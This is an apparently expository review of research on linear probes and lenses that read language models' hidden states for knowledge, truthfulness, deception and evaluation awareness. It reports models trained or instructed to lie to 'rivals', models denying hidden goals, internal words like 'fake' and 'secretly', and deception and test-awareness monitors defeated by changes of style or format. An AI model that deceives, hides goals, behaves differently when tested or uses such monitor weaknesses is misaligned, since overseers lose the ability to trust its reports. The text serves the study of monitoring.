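| Model | Knowledge probe, AUC | Verbalisation probe, AUC | Cosine between the directions |
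|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 |
| DeepSeek R1 Llama 8B | 0.728 | 0.902 | 0.349 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 |

The directions differ but are clearly related. Even Llama's cosine of 0.255 is about 16 times the typical size for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Some of the difference between them may be noise, because a probe that barely works gives a poor estimate of its direction. Across all seven models, the cosine tended to be higher where the knowledge probe worked better (rank correlation 0.82).

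Xiros and colleagues conclude that when a model invents an answer to an unsolvable problem, mainly the verbalisation changes, not the knowledge. They compared how often each probe's result changed when the prompt included a warning that the problem was probably unsolvable. In Gemma, only the verbalisation probe's result changed in 55.2% of cases, and only the knowledge probe's result changed in 8.4%.

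Much of this difference comes from how the labels were defined. Whether a problem is solvable doesn't depend on the prompt, and the researchers trained the probes on states from all the prompts together, so the training rewarded a knowledge probe for ignoring the prompt. The model's response changes with the prompt, so the verbalisation probe's predictions had to change too. Some gap between the probes was therefore likely, however the model represents solvability.

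The knowledge label also comes from the data set, not from a test of what the model believes. The unsolvable problems are edited versions of published ones, and a probe might detect traces of the editing. A score based on the text alone, like Garg's floor, would show how much those traces could affect the probe's result.

The timing of the two signals is more suggestive. In models that reason before answering, the knowledge probe worked about equally well from the start of the reasoning onward. The verbalisation probe began lower, overtook it partway through and peaked in the final answer. The model may detect early that something is wrong and form its verdict later, but any probe for a verdict should improve as the verdict gets closer.

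Interventions gave mixed results. Adding the verbalisation direction to Qwen3 4B's states, alone or together with the knowledge direction, made the model declare solvable problems unsolvable, with the rate of these false alarms rising from 1% to roughly 60–80% at high strengths. When the researchers steered only at tokens where the knowledge probe's probability of "unsolvable" was above one half, false alarms stayed low and the model still declined more of the unsolvable problems. Steering along both directions worked best in Qwen3 4B, while the knowledge direction alone worked best in Qwen3 30B. In Gemma and Llama, the same edits changed the probes' readings but had no detectable effect on how often the model declined. Llama's states contain both signals, but this experiment produced no evidence that either one controls the answer.

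An unreviewed forum post reports a much wider gap in Llama 3.1 8B on 3,369 general questions. At layer 15, a linear probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two kinds), but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions it answered lay slightly further towards the unanswerable side than those it declined, so a weak internal signal doesn't seem to explain the wrong answers.

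The model also declined 641 of 2,337 answerable questions (27.4%), according to the post's counts. Its refusals were barely related to whether a question was answerable. That isn't necessarily a fault, since the model may not know the answer to an answerable question. The answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources, so the probe may have learned to recognise how people write deliberately unanswerable questions. The post includes no intervention to test whether the model uses the direction.

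### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* tests the ambiguity with a game in which the researcher controls both the true answer and the false one. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. Each prompt also assigns two new letters to the two values, so a probe can't succeed by learning which letter comes next.

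With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are identical. A truth probe and an expected-answer probe fitted on allies are therefore the same probe, a situation the paper calls *perfect aliasing*. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so for this one probe

AUC for the expected answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

A truth probe that scores 0.006 on rivals would score 0.994 if it were scored as a probe for the expected answer. Truth probes fitted on affirmative statements fail on negated ones for much the same reason.

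The fix is to fit the probe on allies and rivals together, with the true bit as the label. The table shows AUC for the true bit at the last layer, on new trials with rivals.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on allies | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instructed to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
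| Gemma 2 9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by reward with other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The model in the last row gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, so it was wrong about half the time. Its ally probe didn't reverse, so a low score depends on what the model has learned to do as well as on the labels.

The probe fitted on both roles isn't simply the ally probe turned round. Code each bit as +1 or −1, and the user's role as +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. Then

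true bit = expected answer × role

A linear probe cannot compute this product from the expected answer and the role alone, so the state must also contain either the true bit itself or a feature that already combines the two. In four of the models trained by reward, the directions of the two probes had a cosine of 0.53–0.59 at the last layer.

The better probe also had about 700 training examples instead of 350, and someone had to label the lies. The paper doesn't compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so it shows that the bit was recoverable but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Ally probes also recovered the bit perfectly at earlier layers in the models plotted, which suggests that reading a middle layer may avoid the problem with less data and labeling.

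Because the prompt contains the secret bit, the probe could be reading a copy of the input. In a second version, the model had to work out the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues under a stated rule. In an instructed Gemma model, a probe fitted on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000. When the prompt stated the bit, it was readable by layer 4. This difference makes direct copying unlikely in the second version. But no model lied reliably in that version, so the strongest result in the table still comes from prompts that state the bit.

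A further experiment shows that a change of prompt can easily look like a change in the model. The researcher gave Llama 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and fitted a new ally probe for each one. These probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals. A single probe, fitted under another instruction and reused unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 and the old one 0.986 on the same trials, although both were perfect on allies. Anyone using only the new probes would have wrongly concluded that some instructions hide the truth.

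Recovering the bit doesn't mean the model uses it. Adding the better truth direction to the reward-trained Gemma's states made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

### What a model is ready to put into words

Between knowing something and saying it, there may be a stage at which a model could say it if the occasion arose. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces the *Jacobian lens* to look for this stage. For a state h after layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a small change would alter the final-layer states at that position and all later ones. They average this over 1,000 varied texts to obtain a matrix J(ℓ), then score the vocabulary:

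lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

where W is the output matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The logit lens skips J(ℓ) and treats an intermediate state as if it were already a final one. Averaging over many texts is meant to capture what a state generally disposes a model to say, whether or not it says it this time.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and "introspect deeply", it wrote only the numbers. In the middle layers, the lens gave high scores to words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", and to "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed. In the last few layers, the next number scored highest. This agrees with the studies of translation and multiple choice, in which the final layers handle the next word.

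Some of the unspoken words are relevant to safety. During alignment evaluations, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise hadn't. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

The researchers also have evidence that these representations affect the model's behaviour. When they suppressed the representations, a model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in conversations without interruptions, and removing the representations that this training had added largely undid the improvement.

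The lens is attractive for monitoring because it needs no labelled truths and so avoids the ambiguity that affects truth probes. But it reads what a model is ready to say, which can include a lie. If "Africa" and "Asia" both appear at the end of a question about Kenya, the lens doesn't show which one the model takes to be true. It also misses most of a model's features, its results are noisy in about the first third of the layers, and its basic version finds only concepts that have a single token. It has separate vectors for "Africa" and "African", so it doesn't by itself separate a fact from its form.

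### A change of style can defeat a deception probe

A monitor also has to keep working when only the wording changes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 3 models that had answered 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts, one requesting honest answers and the other deliberately false ones. The probes distinguished the two conditions almost perfectly. Kumar then added an instruction to answer in one of eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean, formal and sarcastic.

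The average AUC fell to 0.652 in the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 at 4 billion, 0.609 at 12 billion and 0.485 at 27 billion. Asking for pirate speech was enough to disable the monitor in the largest model. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which removes the superficial cues the probe had learned.

Training on four of the styles as well as plain answers seemed to solve the problem. The new probe scored 0.983 on the other four styles in the largest model. Kumar infers that the collapse came from narrow training data. However, the second experiment also used a different layer, and the published scores make it possible to separate the two changes:

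| Probe on Gemma 3 27B | Plain answers | Styles used in the extra training | Other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 27, plain training | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Layer 34, plain training | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Layer 34, plain and four styles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On the other styles, changing the layer raised the average by 0.44, and the extra training raised it by a further 0.06. The varied data may also have helped Kumar choose layer 34, since that choice came during the second experiment. Plain answers alone gave little reason to prefer either layer, so Haller and colleagues' fixed choice of layer could have misled them too.

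It isn't clear that any of these probes detects lying. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive answers, the model gave the right answer despite its instructions. The probe scored these almost the same as the real lies (AUC of 0.998 and 1.000 in the largest model). The probe evidently detects that the model is working under an instruction to deceive. That could still be useful, but a model that starts lying unprompted has no such instruction to detect. On a data set where the model's answers contradict beliefs that researchers had estimated separately, the largest model's probe scored 0.147, far below chance.

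### Probes for whether a model is being tested

Format causes a similar problem when researchers measure *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test results can't be trusted, so researchers have trained probes to look for this awareness in the hidden states. They usually compare benchmark questions with ordinary chat messages, but benchmark questions are more rigidly laid out, so a probe could be detecting the layout instead.

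Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used Llama 3.1 8B to study all four combinations of a prompt's purpose (test or ordinary use) and format (benchmark or casual). Real user requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems represented ordinary use in benchmark format, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark represented tests in casual format. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

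| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe classified by format in every row. Tone made almost no difference. When user requests became formal and academic but kept their free layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. Changing the answer options and layout therefore affected this probe the way changing the style affected Kumar's probes.

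*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the second kind of training as recovering a genuine signal of context, but the design doesn't quite establish that. Crossing format with context removed format as a confound and left the source of the text as one. Both kinds of ordinary prompt came from a single collection of chats, and none of the test prompts did, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting what people tend to ask in that collection. It is also hard to see how one opening line of a dialogue could reveal that it belongs to a test.

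Even with the layout held constant, the result depends on how the researcher describes a test. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six introductions that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, and followed each with the same tasks. Subtracting one average state from the other in each of the 36 pairings gives a direction. Directions from the same pair of introductions, computed on different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different pairs averaged 0.37. An average of 0.37 is well above chance, so the directions have something in common, but much of each one is specific to its wording.

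The choice of introduction can reverse a conclusion. Earlier studies disagreed about whether evaluation awareness grows or shrinks with model size. In four Qwen2.5 models, Noël kept the evaluation introduction the same and changed only the introduction for ordinary use. The correlation between score and model size went from +0.94 to −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

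Testing more items would hardly make comparisons of models more repeatable. The usual design, with one pair of introductions, had a reliability of 0.018 on a scale where 1 means a perfectly repeatable comparison. Unlimited test items would raise this to 0.021, while unlimited introductions would raise it to 0.541. The effect of each introduction differs between models, and only using a variety of introductions can average out these differences.

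### Training data that separate the labels

These failures suggest that a monitor's training data should include lies and honest answers in the same styles and layouts and from the same sources, so that none of these properties predicts the label. Hollinsworth and colleagues made the largest attempt so far to build such a dataset. It has 163,016 conversations from 28 kinds of setting, and half of the conversations contain a knowing falsehood.

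Most of the conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The earlier answer may be true or false, and the reply may be yes or no:

| Earlier answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| True | honest | false |
| False | false | honest |

Neither the earlier answer nor the reply predicts a falsehood on its own, so a probe has to detect whether they match. The researchers can also insert each reply in turn and subtract one probe score from the other, which cancels any effect the prompt itself has on the score.

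The most demanding test used two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have it, so the same denial was a lie only when that model gave it. Without the models' reasoning, a text monitor could not tell the lies from the honest denials. The best probe distinguished the two models' internal states with an AUC of 99.5%. At its usual threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Some unrelated difference between the two models could explain this result, but probes could also distinguish a model's real hidden goal from other goals, with an AUC of up to 99.7%.

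That probe is a small transformer that combines states from six layers and many tokens. A probe of that size might itself do some of the comparison between the model's answer and its knowledge, so its success is weaker evidence than a linear probe's would be that the model represents its own honesty in a simple form. This hardly matters for monitoring, provided the probe keeps working on new cases. The training conversations are mostly artificial, and only 5.5% include any reasoning by the model.

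A reader could also check nearly all the lies in them against the conversation or well-known facts. Christiano and colleagues were worried about questions whose answers no person knows. The hidden-goal tests come closer to this, since nothing in the transcript reveals the lie, but the researchers could label those denials only because they knew which goals the models had been trained to have.
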